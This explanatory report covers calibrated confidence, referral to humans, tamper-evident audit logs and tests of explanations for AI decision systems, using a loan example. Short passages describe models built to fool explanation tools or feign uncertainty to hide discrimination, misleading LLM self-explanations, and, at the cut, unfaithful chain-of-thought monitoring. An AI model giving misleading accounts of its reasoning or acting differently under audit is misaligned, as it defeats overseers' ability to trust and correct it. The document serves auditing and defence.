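4. For a new applicant, it includes every outcome that would score 0.72 or less, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 28%.

The applicant with a 50% risk of default gets the set {repay, default}, because both outcomes pass the 28% threshold. This set rules out neither outcome, so the bank sends the case to a person. An applicant with a 10% risk gets {repay}. Everyone whose risk is between 28% and 72% gets both outcomes.

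A different model can give the same applicant a different set. If the 90th smallest score were 0.40, an outcome would need a probability of at least 60% to be included, so an applicant at 50% would get an empty set. An empty set means that neither outcome is typical of the cases the model handled well. The bank should send these applicants to a person too.

### Why the sets contain the truth nine times in ten

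The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the 99 old cases and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. Cases drawn independently from the same population satisfy this assumption.

The new applicant also has a score, 1 minus the probability assigned to the actual outcome, which can't be computed until that outcome is known. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, this score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100 when combined with the 99 old scores, so it has exactly a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, it is no larger than the 90th smallest old score, 0.72, so the set contains the true outcome.

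The guarantee holds even when the model is poor. A poor model gives low probabilities to the true outcomes, which raises the threshold score and puts more outcomes into each set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) that the guarantee holds for any scoring rule and any number of calibration cases. They call the choice of scoring rule the most important decision in practice, because it determines how large and informative the sets are.

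Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, recast the argument as a statistical test. For each possible outcome, the bank adds the new applicant with that outcome to the old cases and tests whether the combined data still look exchangeable. The set contains the outcomes that pass. They also give a short proof of the known result that any method with this guarantee for all exchangeable data must be a form of conformal prediction. A supplier who promises the same guarantee without further assumptions is therefore selling a form of conformal prediction, whatever the product is called.

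### Lucky and unlucky calibration samples

The 90% is an average over all the samples of 99 loans that the bank might have drawn. The bank has drawn only one sample, and it will use the resulting threshold for thousands of applicants.

Coverage over all future cases varies from sample to sample, following a Beta distribution. With 99 cases in the sample, the distribution is Beta(90,10), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 points. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the guarantee fixes only the mean. With 99 cases, coverage is below 90% for 46% of samples and below 85% for about 6%.

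A bank that checks its prediction sets on a small batch will see coverage vary even more. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the distribution of observed coverage for a batch of any size. For the next 100 applicants, its formula gives a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so an observed coverage of 85% would not show that anything had gone wrong.

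Hospitals often have far fewer than 99 labelled cases to spare. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object to the common claim that conformal prediction works with calibration sets of any size. They trained a model to sort images of colon tissue into nine types and calibrated it many times with a coverage target of 90%. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared. They argue that the standard guarantee in effect assumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use, whereas a hospital calibrates once, or rarely, and then treats many patients.

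The theorem is still correct. The Beta distribution predicts that 20% of calibration samples of 10 will give coverage below 85%, which is almost exactly what Kladny and colleagues measured. They criticize how people use the theorem, and they are right that being "valid for any sample size" is a poor reason to calibrate a diagnostic tool on ten patients.

A bank that wants more certainty can use a stricter threshold, described by Angelopoulos and colleagues, that keeps coverage above the target in all but a chosen share of samples. For the loan, taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th would cut the chance of coverage below 90% from 46% to about 2.5%, but more applicants would get both outcomes and go to a person.

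### Groups and individuals

The 90% coverage is also an average over applicants. If 10% of applicants default, giving everyone the set {repay} achieves 90% coverage but misses the true outcome for every defaulter. The worked example could come close to this, because nine of the 99 past loans may score above 0.72, and all nine may be defaults to which the model gave a risk below 28%.

Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder form of this in a model that distinguishes seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was higher than the overall figure for ordinary moles and lower for melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They also give a hypothetical case in which coverage is 90% overall but 92% for white patients and 62% for Black patients, who make up 5% of the total.

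If the bank knows which groups it cares about, it can calibrate each one separately, using that group's sorted scores to set its threshold. The guarantee then holds for each group, but each needs enough cases. With fewer than nine cases, no threshold can deliver 90% coverage, so the prediction for everyone in the group includes both outcomes. To collect 99 defaults at a default rate of 10%, the bank needs the records of about 990 loans.

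An applicant might reasonably want more than a guarantee for a group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Patients would want the 95% to apply to people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

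No useful method can guarantee that its sets will be right at least 90% of the time for a particular applicant without assumptions about the data. Nobody in the bank's records has exactly this applicant's income, debts and account history. People with exactly these details might always default or always repay, and the bank's records would look the same either way. A method that is right at least 90% of the time in both cases must include "default" in at least 90% of its sets for this applicant, and "repay" in at least 90% as well. The set must therefore contain at least 1.8 outcomes on average, which also follows from Tibshirani and colleagues' theorem. A method that ignored the application, and listed both outcomes nine times in ten and none otherwise, would be right just as often with the same average set size.

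This applies to every applicant whose exact details have no real chance of recurring, even if the actual relation between income and default is smooth, because the method has to allow for the possibility that it isn't.

Barber and colleagues found that a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of the population, is also impractical. Essentially, no method can meet it better than by raising overall coverage to 99.5%, which makes the prediction sets very wide. Guarantees become practical for a limited family of groups, such as patients who resemble one another on chosen measures. Otherwise, the guarantee depends on the assumption that similar people have similar outcomes, and is only as good as that assumption. A letter that uses conformal prediction to tell an applicant that their own prediction is "90% certain" would be wrong.

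### When the cases change

Exchangeability fails when the population changes. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a model to find tumour tissue in images from three clinics. Coverage met the target on images from the same clinics but not on images from two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics brought coverage back to the target. Changing only the proportion of tumour images also invalidated the guarantee, so a recession that doubles the share of borrowers who default could do the same for a bank's model.

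Even without a recession, the bank's calibration cases differ from the people who apply, because the cases exclude applicants the bank refused. They are also old, because the bank must wait some time to learn whether a borrower will repay.

Adaptive methods correct the threshold as outcomes come in. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, the system adjusts its working error rate after every case:

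$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here *α* is the target error rate, *α_t* is the rate used for case *t*, and *err_t* is 1 if the set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise. The step size *γ* controls how fast the system reacts. With a target of 10% and their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 9.55%, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it from 10% to 10.05%, so nine hits cancel one miss.

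The long-run share of misses approaches 10% for any sequence of data. The proof does not assume exchangeability and relies only on the fact that the working rate cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. With these settings, the number of misses can differ from the target by at most 181, however long the system runs. That is up to 18 percentage points over 1,000 cases and 1.8 over 10,000.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of share price volatility. For the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, fixed calibration failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version kept coverage near 90%. They show results for four of the twelve stocks they tested, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, and report that the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

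A system could reach a long-run average of 90% by listing every outcome 90% of the time and no outcomes the rest of the time, so a bank also has to check the size of the sets. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a later method with bounds that apply over shorter periods and do not require knowing the size of the shift in advance.

Strict control of the average also has a drawback when the data are stable. Over a million cases, perfectly calibrated 90% sets would miss 100,000 outcomes, give or take about 300 by chance. Gibbs and Candès's limit allows a deviation of only 181, so the system has to keep widening and narrowing its sets to offset chance variation. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a system can do essentially as well on stable data as ordinary conformal prediction if the permitted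 deviation grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of cases, as chance variation does, but not if the limit is tighter. Their algorithm uses the ordinary sets and overrides them only when the running total is about to break the limit.

All of these adaptive methods require the true outcome soon after each prediction. A share price is known the next day and a biopsy result within days or weeks, but it may take years to find out whether a borrower repays a loan. Adaptive calibration therefore suits forecasting much better than lending.

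### Passing cases to a person

If every two-outcome set goes to the loan officer, the coverage guarantee does not ensure that the cases left to the machine are safe. Mehrtens and colleagues give two ways of reaching 90% coverage with two possible outcomes. In the first, 80% of the sets contain only the correct outcome, 10% contain only the wrong one, and 10% contain both. In the second, 90% contain both outcomes and 10% contain only the wrong one, so every single-outcome set is wrong. In practice, single-outcome sets are usually more accurate than the rest, but that comes from the model's own confidence and not from conformal prediction.

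In selective prediction, the system answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and passes other cases to a person. Chow's rule, from 1957, sets the threshold from the losses assigned to a wrong answer and a referral. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a referral a loss of 0.2, the system should answer when its chance of error is at most 0.2, which means a confidence of at least 80%. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals rarely cost a lender the same. A default may cost far more than a lost customer, in which case approvals need a higher confidence threshold than refusals.

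A system might give 1,000 applicants calibrated risk scores, with 800 scored at 4%, 120 at 20%, 60 at 50%, and 20 at 70%. It then predicts the more likely outcome for each applicant.

| Minimum confidence | Share of cases answered | Expected errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.2% |
| 60% | 94% | 6.6% |
| 75% | 92% | 6.1% |
| 90% | 80% | 4.0% |

At the strictest setting, the officer receives 200 applications, including 68 of the 100 expected defaults. The other 32 are among the 800 people whom the system expects to repay, and no threshold can remove them because the model cannot distinguish between these applicants. The error rate in the last column also excludes the officer's decisions. If the officer decides the 200 hard cases no better than the model would have, that rate falls but the bank gains nothing.

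The trade-off depends on how well the model's confidence ranks its errors, so temperature scaling improves it very little. Rabanser divides the shortfall from perfect ranking into noise in the outcomes, the limits of the model, ranking mistakes, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. More training data or a larger model can reduce some of these, but not the noise.

The bank can also attach a guarantee to the cases answered. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a procedure that, with a chosen probability, keeps the accuracy of accepted predictions above a set level. Stricter guarantees need more calibration data. On the tumour images, 10,000 calibration images supported higher guaranteed accuracies than 1,000 did.

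Operators can also use referrals to hide deliberate decisions. Rabanser shows that an operator can train a model to be artificially unsure about a chosen group while keeping its overall accuracy high. A lender could send everyone from one district to a slow manual queue and blame the model's uncertainty. The thesis proposes a defence that checks calibration on a reference dataset and uses a cryptographic proof to show that the reported confidence came from the model under audit. The calibration check can detect artificial uncertainty because it makes the model underconfident. For example, the model may report 60% confidence on cases that it gets right 95% of the time.

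### Confidence from language models

Unlike a loan model, which chooses between two outcomes, a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose the bank uses a language model to read employment contracts and asks when an applicant's contract ends. Engineers have three main ways to assign a confidence level to the reply.

The model computes a probability for each token, a word or part of a word, as it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. This takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the numbers. But the product falls as replies get longer, so engineers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Token probabilities also depend on wording. If the model splits its probability between "31 March" and "the end of March", each gets a lower probability although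 they mean the same thing. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the final answer can have a probability close to 1 because the reasoning has already reached that answer. Some suppliers don't release token probabilities.

Repeated answers get around the wording. The system asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and groups the replies by meaning, often by having a second model judge whether two replies imply each other. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the replies spread over the groups:

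$$H=-\sum_{g} p_g\ln p_g$$

Here *p_g* is the share of replies in group *g*. If seven replies give 31 March, two give 31 May and one describes the job as permanent, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten give 31 March in different words, it is zero. As in an ensemble, disagreement indicates uncertainty, but here all the replies come from one model, so if it makes the same mistake every time, the entropy is also zero.

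Stated confidence is the simplest of the three methods. The bank asks the model to add a percentage to its reply. This works with any model, but the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of the reply, and the method doesn't ensure that it matches how often such replies are right.

| Method | Extra computing per reply | Requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Access to the model's probabilities |
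| Semantic entropy, ten replies | Nearly ten times the writing, plus the comparisons | A way to compare meanings |
| Stated confidence | A few more tokens | Only the text |

When the contract is long and the answer is short, generating ten replies takes much less than ten times the computation of generating one, because the system can read the contract once and reuse that work. But if the model reasons at length before each reply, ten replies take the full ten times as much, and an officer may not want to wait.

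None of the three numbers starts out as a calibrated probability, and the bank must test how close each one comes. It can treat each number as a raw score, compare it with the results for several hundred contracts that staff have checked, and then apply Platt scaling or set a threshold for referral. The limits described above also apply here, including the need for checked contracts that resemble the new ones.

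This procedure requires that someone can eventually mark the reply right or wrong. Delacroix and colleagues argue that professionals often face questions where this is impossible, and give the example of a doctor deciding whether to document possible domestic abuse. Reasonable doctors may interpret the same visits differently, and more data would not settle the disagreement. Ten replies from a language model might split evenly on such a question, and the entropy would be the same as if they had split because the model did not know a contract's end date. Delacroix and colleagues would rather have the system point out what is open to interpretation, in terms the profession itself has developed, than attach a percentage.

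## How audit records are built and protected against alteration

If an applicant sues a year after being refused a loan, the bank has to show what its model predicted, why the loan officer refused the application, and that nobody has edited the record since.

### One record, field by field

Suppose the bank refers every application with a risk between 30% and 60% to a senior officer. Its record of the refusal might look like this.

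| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,213; 14 May 2026, 10:32 | Which decision was this, and when did the model score it? |
| Input | Pointer to the stored application and credit file | What information did the model have? |
| Versions | Credit model 4.2, explanation software 1.9 | Which software produced the score and the reasons? |
| Output | 50% risk of default | What did the model predict? |
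| Confidence | {repay, default} at 90% coverage, calibrated in March | How far could the officer rely on the score? |
| Explanation | Missed payments 20.8 points, debt ratio 15.8, account age 3.3; baseline: all applicants | Why was the score above average? |
| Rule in force | Refer from 30% to 60% | What policy did the bank apply to the score? |
| Reviewer | Officer 117, opened the case at 10:41, "income unconfirmed" | Who reviewed the case, and on what grounds? |
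| Final action | Refused at 10:49 | What did the bank do? |

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a standard format with similar fields and three levels of detail. At the lightest level, a valid record includes the output and the time but need not name the model. That is too little information for a loan decision, and Solozobov reserves the fullest level for high-stakes decisions. If a person overrides the system, the format requires the system's output, the person's decision, the time, a pseudonym for the person and a reason.

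Some events, such as an appeal or a default two years after a loan is approved, happen after the software has closed the record. Solozobov's format logs them in new records that point back to the original, which stays unchanged.

The loan record lists model 4.2 but not who approved the bank's use of it. Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library for the audit trail they propose. All entries in the trail use the same identifiers for models and deployments, so a reviewer can trace model 4.2 to the person who approved it. They suggest that stricter versions of the format could require an approval entry before any deployment.

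Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a log for AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions such as querying a database. Each entry has eight fields: the proposed action, the rules checked, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information consulted, the software versions, and who delegated the task. In a simulated incident, they looked for the check on one destructive command. A text search of plain logs returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search of the structured field returned only the correct one.

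### From a hash to a published root

Anyone with access to the bank's database could change 50% to 65% in record 48,213, which would make the refusal look routine. Detecting such a change starts with a hash, a short code that software computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.

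A hash stored beside its record offers little protection, because whoever edits the record can recompute the hash too. A hash chain therefore includes each record's predecessor:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here *r_i* is record *i*, *H* is the hash function, and the double bar means that the software joins the two pieces before hashing them. If someone edits record 48,213 and recomputes its hash, the hash stored for record 48,214 no longer matches, because it was computed from the old one.

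In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a chain of this kind with 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings, and verification caught all of them. As Nakrani notes, the result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

The chain does not stop an intruder who alters a record and then rewrites every later one. In Nakrani's tests, recording 100,000 events took about four seconds, so rebuilding a chain of that length would take about as long. A plain chain also does not reveal the removal of its newest records, because the remaining records still form a valid chain.

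A chain is also inconvenient for proving things to outsiders. To show the applicant's lawyer that record 48,213 belongs to the log, the bank would have to hand over data about every later record. A Merkle tree needs far less. With eight records, it works like this:

1. The software hashes each record, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, then two, then a single hash called the root.
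2. To prove that record 3 is included, the bank supplies three hashes: one for record 4, one for records 1 and 2 together, and one for records 5 to 8 together.
3. The lawyer hashes record 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 1,048,576 records (2 to the power of 20) contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and reveals no other applicant's data to the lawyer.

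The lawyer still needs to know that the root came from the bank. The bank can sign it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) points out that the auditor must obtain the public key independently, because a forger could store a false key beside a false signature. The signature protects against outsiders, but the bank could still rewrite its log and sign the new root.

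To guard against this, the bank has to put the root somewhere the bank cannot alter it. It can send the root to a timestamping service, enter it in a public log run by someone else, or write it to a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what each layer adds. Their hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of ten positions but missed those at the last, because no record follows it. Adding Merkle trees caught those too. If the operator kept two complete versions of the log and showed each to a different person, only the published roots exposed the discrepancy.

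They estimate that publishing 1,000 roots, covering 100,000 records, would cost about $2.30 on a secondary blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed in advance on a trusted intermediary. A bank and its regulator can agree on one, so a timestamping service should be enough for them. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, aims to use EU-qualified timestamps and seals. European law presumes that data carrying them has not been altered.

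Someone could still rewrite, unnoticed, the records that the bank has added since it last published a root. At one record per second and 100 records per root, this window lasts 100 seconds.

### Decisions that never reach the log

A record can also go missing without tampering. To save time, many systems return their answer first and write the record in the background. If the server crashes in between, the officer has the score but the log has no entry for it. Even a database that reports a record as saved may hold it only in memory, where a crash could erase it.

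In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, for example to issue a refund. The service answers only after the database has written the record to disk. If it cannot store the record, it returns an error instead of a decision. Shaw ran it 70 times with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, cut connections and full storage, and compared the log with the clients' own notes of what they had received. All 125,112 decisions that reached a client were in the log exactly once.

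Shaw then switched the database to a faster setting that confirms records before they reach the disk, and crashed it five times. The database lost the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run, but all five chains still passed verification.

Waiting for each record to be written to disk slows a system down. Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, gives the caller a signed receipt for each decision, stating whether the record is on disk. Without waiting, it handled 27,193 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for each record, it handled about 242 a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds. Shaw's service, which does more work per decision, sustained about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation, on a laptop. That is about five million a day, so a lender has little reason to risk losing records by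 not waiting. A system that logs thousands of events a second may have to write them in batches.

The operator must also decide what the system does when the log is down. A loan desk can stop and wait, but a hospital alarm should keep working and leave a marker that a decision went unrecorded. Shaw tested this option too, and every action that ran under it left either a record or a marker.

Strict recording also creates the opposite error, in which the log contains a decision that the client never received or received too late to use. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests got no answer although the log contained a decision for them, and 4,548 decisions arrived too late. An entry shows that the system reached a decision, but not that anyone acted on it, so the loan record needs a separate field for the final action.

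### What the 2026 prototypes cost to run

Four of these designs exist as working prototypes built for AI audit records.

| Prototype | What it records | Measured cost per record | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues' library | Training, deployment, use and approvals | None reported | A worked demonstration |
| AuditWeave | The sources and steps behind a conclusion | 22 microseconds | 10,000 generated events |
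| Agent Flight Recorder | Actions of AI agents | 48 microseconds, 512 bytes | Simulated events, plus 38 from real coding tasks |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 | Decisions of a rule-based filter | 142 microseconds, or 16 milliseconds when it waits for the disk | One fixed rule on one computer |

In tests by Agent Flight Recorder's developers, plain logging without hashing or signing took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event. With hashing and signing, about one event in a hundred took much longer than the rest, up to 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch and triggered the signing of a new root. A language model usually takes far longer than that to reply, so hashing and signing add relatively little delay.

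The developers of all four systems ran the tests themselves, and none of their papers names an organisation that uses the system for real decisions, so on the scale of adoption they are available tools at best. Beshane rebuilt RuntimeGuard-AI because the released prototype did not reproduce the performance reported in an earlier paper, which shows why outside tests matter.

### Running the decision again

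A reviewer who doubts the 50% can load model 4.2, enter the stored application and check whether the score is the same. It should be for a credit model made of decision trees. Language model outputs are harder to reproduce, even when the operator sets the model to always choose the most probable word.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Chips that run language models keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

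Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order changes. A server processes several users' requests together and splits up its long sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The lab asked a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All of them shared the same first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the texts then diverged further. To replay one reply exactly, the bank would have to recreate how busy the server was at 10:32 that morning.

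The lab's fix makes the chip add numbers in the same order however many requests it handles. With the fix, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Others have found larger slowdowns. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in a server's output when a single request in a batch needed a repeatable answer, and suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly limit the technique to debugging and verification.

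*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the slowdown by filling the empty places in a batch, so that its size stays constant while the model generates its answer. One generation step took 19.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server, 88.4 with the earlier kind of fix and 32.6 with *CoRun*. However, the guarantee holds only if the hardware and software stay the same. A bank that replays a decision a year later may have replaced both, and it controls neither if it rents the model from a supplier.

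An approximate check may be enough to show which model was running. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that reruns the stored request on a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed, then measures how closely the stored reply matches the result. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether the supplier had used a heavily compressed version of the model. A bank can get a trusted copy of a model with public weights, but usually not of a closed one.

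Agents add another difficulty because they can reach the same decision through different steps. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on invented financial cases. In one task, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case with a negative trade price, the agent quarantined the record all three times but called the tool that alerts a human only once. A replay that compares only the final decisions would miss these differences.

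Whether a decision appears repeatable also depends on how many times it is replayed. If a system gives its usual answer 90% of the time, three runs will all give that answer in 73% of cases, and eight runs in only 43%. An auditor who reports that "the decision was repeatable" should therefore say how many times they ran it. Ren and colleagues propose that auditors replay a sample of decisions and report how often the results match and why any differ.

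Where exact replay is impossible, the bank has to store what passed in and out of the model:

- the full instructions and the request, with the settings actually sent to the supplier
- every document the system retrieved, in the version it used
- each tool call with its inputs and its result, including failed attempts
- the model's complete reply, and the decision that other software extracted from it

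The reviewer can then read the stored reply and rerun only the ordinary software around the model. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 records from a system that develops trading strategies, using the language model's saved proposals. When the files were ordered by work stage and linked to one another, an AI auditor found all the evidence it looked for and could replay all 44 decisions. With the same files in no particular order, it found 43% of the evidence and could replay none of the decisions.

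### False entries, missing entries and the duty to delete

A hash chain protects false entries from alteration just as it protects true ones. If Officer 117 approves or refuses every referred case within five seconds and types "reviewed in full", verification will still succeed. Nakrani states the assumption that the chain covers what the software recorded, whether or not the recording was honest.

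A log also cannot contain actions that bypass the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which software it is running, although they have not built this. A simpler check is to compare the log with a list from another source, as Shaw did. A bank should have a record for every refusal letter and every new loan account, so a letter or account without one shows that the log is missing an entry. Customers can make a similar check if they keep Beshane's signed receipts, by challenging the bank to produce the matching records.

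The more complete a record is, the more it conflicts with privacy law. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, while the EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) notes that logging counts as data processing under the GDPR. In 2022, Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation whose logs held too much information about people's deletion requests. The paper advises organisations to log only what is essential, keep erased data out of their logs and set an expiry date for old logs. But if the bank deletes record 48,213 from a hash chain, verification fails from that point on.

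One remedy is to chain only a hash of the personal data and store the data elsewhere, where the bank can delete them. A plain hash can still reveal the data. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so anyone who finds the hash of a birth date can try them all in under a second. Adding a secret random number to the data before hashing prevents this, as long as the bank deletes the number with the data.

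Another remedy is to encrypt the personal data and later destroy the key. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an access-control system for agents, clears the encrypted contents of old records but keeps the records. It logs the deletion as a new entry. The chain stays valid because its hashes never covered the encrypted contents directly.

Destroying a record's key works only if nobody can compute the key again. Agent Flight Recorder derives each record's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recreate a destroyed record key. The batch keys come from one master secret, so anyone with that secret can recreate them too. A separate random key for each applicant would avoid this, but the bank would have to look after many more keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, since the remaining details, such as times and identifiers, may still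 point to a person.

Erasure also removes what a later reviewer would need. Without the application and the credit file, the bank can prove that it refused someone on 14 May using model 4.2, but it can no longer recompute the score or check the missed payments. The bank should set the expiry date after the deadlines for appeals and lawsuits, and tell applicants the date.

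## Controlled tests of explanations and confidence estimates

With a sound audit trail, the bank can prove that it told the applicant in May that missed payments were the main reason for the refusal. The trail can't prove that missed payments raised the score, or that applicants with a 50% score default about half the time. Researchers check such claims with controlled tests, in which they choose the model and the data, change something on purpose, and see whether the explanation or the confidence figure responds as it should.

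### Checking an explanation when nobody knows the true reason

A model's true reasons are unknown, so testers cannot check an explanation against them directly. Instead, they make a change whose effect they can predict. They may scramble the model's parameters, remove the inputs that the explanation names, or plant a cause and check whether the explanation includes it.

The crudest check of an explanation method is to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers. This destroys what the network has learned, so explanations of its outputs should change completely. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this on heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, a popular method that gives sharper pictures, drew nearly the same map after the researchers had randomised the network's upper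 layers. Its maps resembled the outlines of the objects in the photograph, which look like a sensible explanation whatever the network does. Passing the check doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because an explanation can depend on the model and still be wrong about it.

Deletion tests are more demanding. The tester removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. In the loan example, the model predicts 50% with all three inputs, 23% without missed payments, 28% without the debt ratio and 45% without account age. Removing missed payments, which have the largest Shapley value, causes the largest drop, so the explanation passes. However, this agreement is partly automatic, because the test and the Shapley values fill in a missing input in the same way. With images, covering a tumour with a grey square creates an unusual picture, so the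 network may be reacting to the square rather than to the tumour's absence.

Testers can build a model with a known cause for its decisions, then check whether an explanation method finds it. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues used this approach to show that a dishonest operator can fool both SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a system's outputs on altered copies of a case. Many of these copies don't resemble any real person's record. The researchers built a model that judged criminal defendants by race alone when a record looked real, and by a harmless made-up input when it looked artificial. Both methods mostly attributed the decisions to the harmless input, though LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. A lender could hide discrimination in the same way, so an auditor should also compare the lender's actual decisions on similar applicants.

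Explanations can conflict even when nobody has manipulated them. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues ran several attribution methods on the same models and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. Some disagreement is legitimate, since methods with different baselines measure different things, but a loan officer still has two rankings and no rule for choosing between them. In the same year, the non-profit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University tested explanation tools from seven companies on models that predict credit-card default. Some tools reliably found inputs connected with a refusal, but no tool was best at every task. Of these early tests, this one is closest to the bank's situation, and it suggests the bank should try a tool on its own model before buying it.

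Papers now often test faithfulness, but they share few definitions. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 17% proposed new measures for evaluating explanations, but only 11% formally defined any goal for an explanation. These percentages are approximate, because the model's answers matched the researchers' on 22 of the 25 they checked by hand.

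### Explanations that help predict the next answer

Language models explain themselves in sentences, which have no attribution scores to add up or rank. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) judge such explanations by whether they help an observer predict what the model will do next.

In one task, a model reads a patient's record, decides whether the patient has heart disease and gives its reasons. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for another patient, whose record differs in at most two features. It predicts once without seeing the reasons and once with them. If it is right 70% of the time without the reasons and 80% with them, the reasons have raised its accuracy by 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, a score of 33%.

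Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. The average score by dataset ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for predicting diabetes. Scores fell short of 100% partly because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For Qwen3-32B, even a perfect predictor could have scored only 78%, still far above the 36% that the explanations achieved.

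Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

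An explanation could also help just because it is plausible, whichever model wrote it. To check, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The replacements were almost as useful. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3 points for the other four families. The difference is consistent across families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings. But most of the benefit evidently comes from a good guess that another capable model could make.

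Language models can also write counterfactual explanations, which name changes to the input that would reverse the model's answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at naming changes that do reverse their answers. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size among small open models but saw no clear trend among commercial ones, so a bank can't assume that the largest model gives the best explanations.

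### Planted hints and written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, in a text called a chain of thought. It resembles a full account of how the model reached its answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can be unfaithful:

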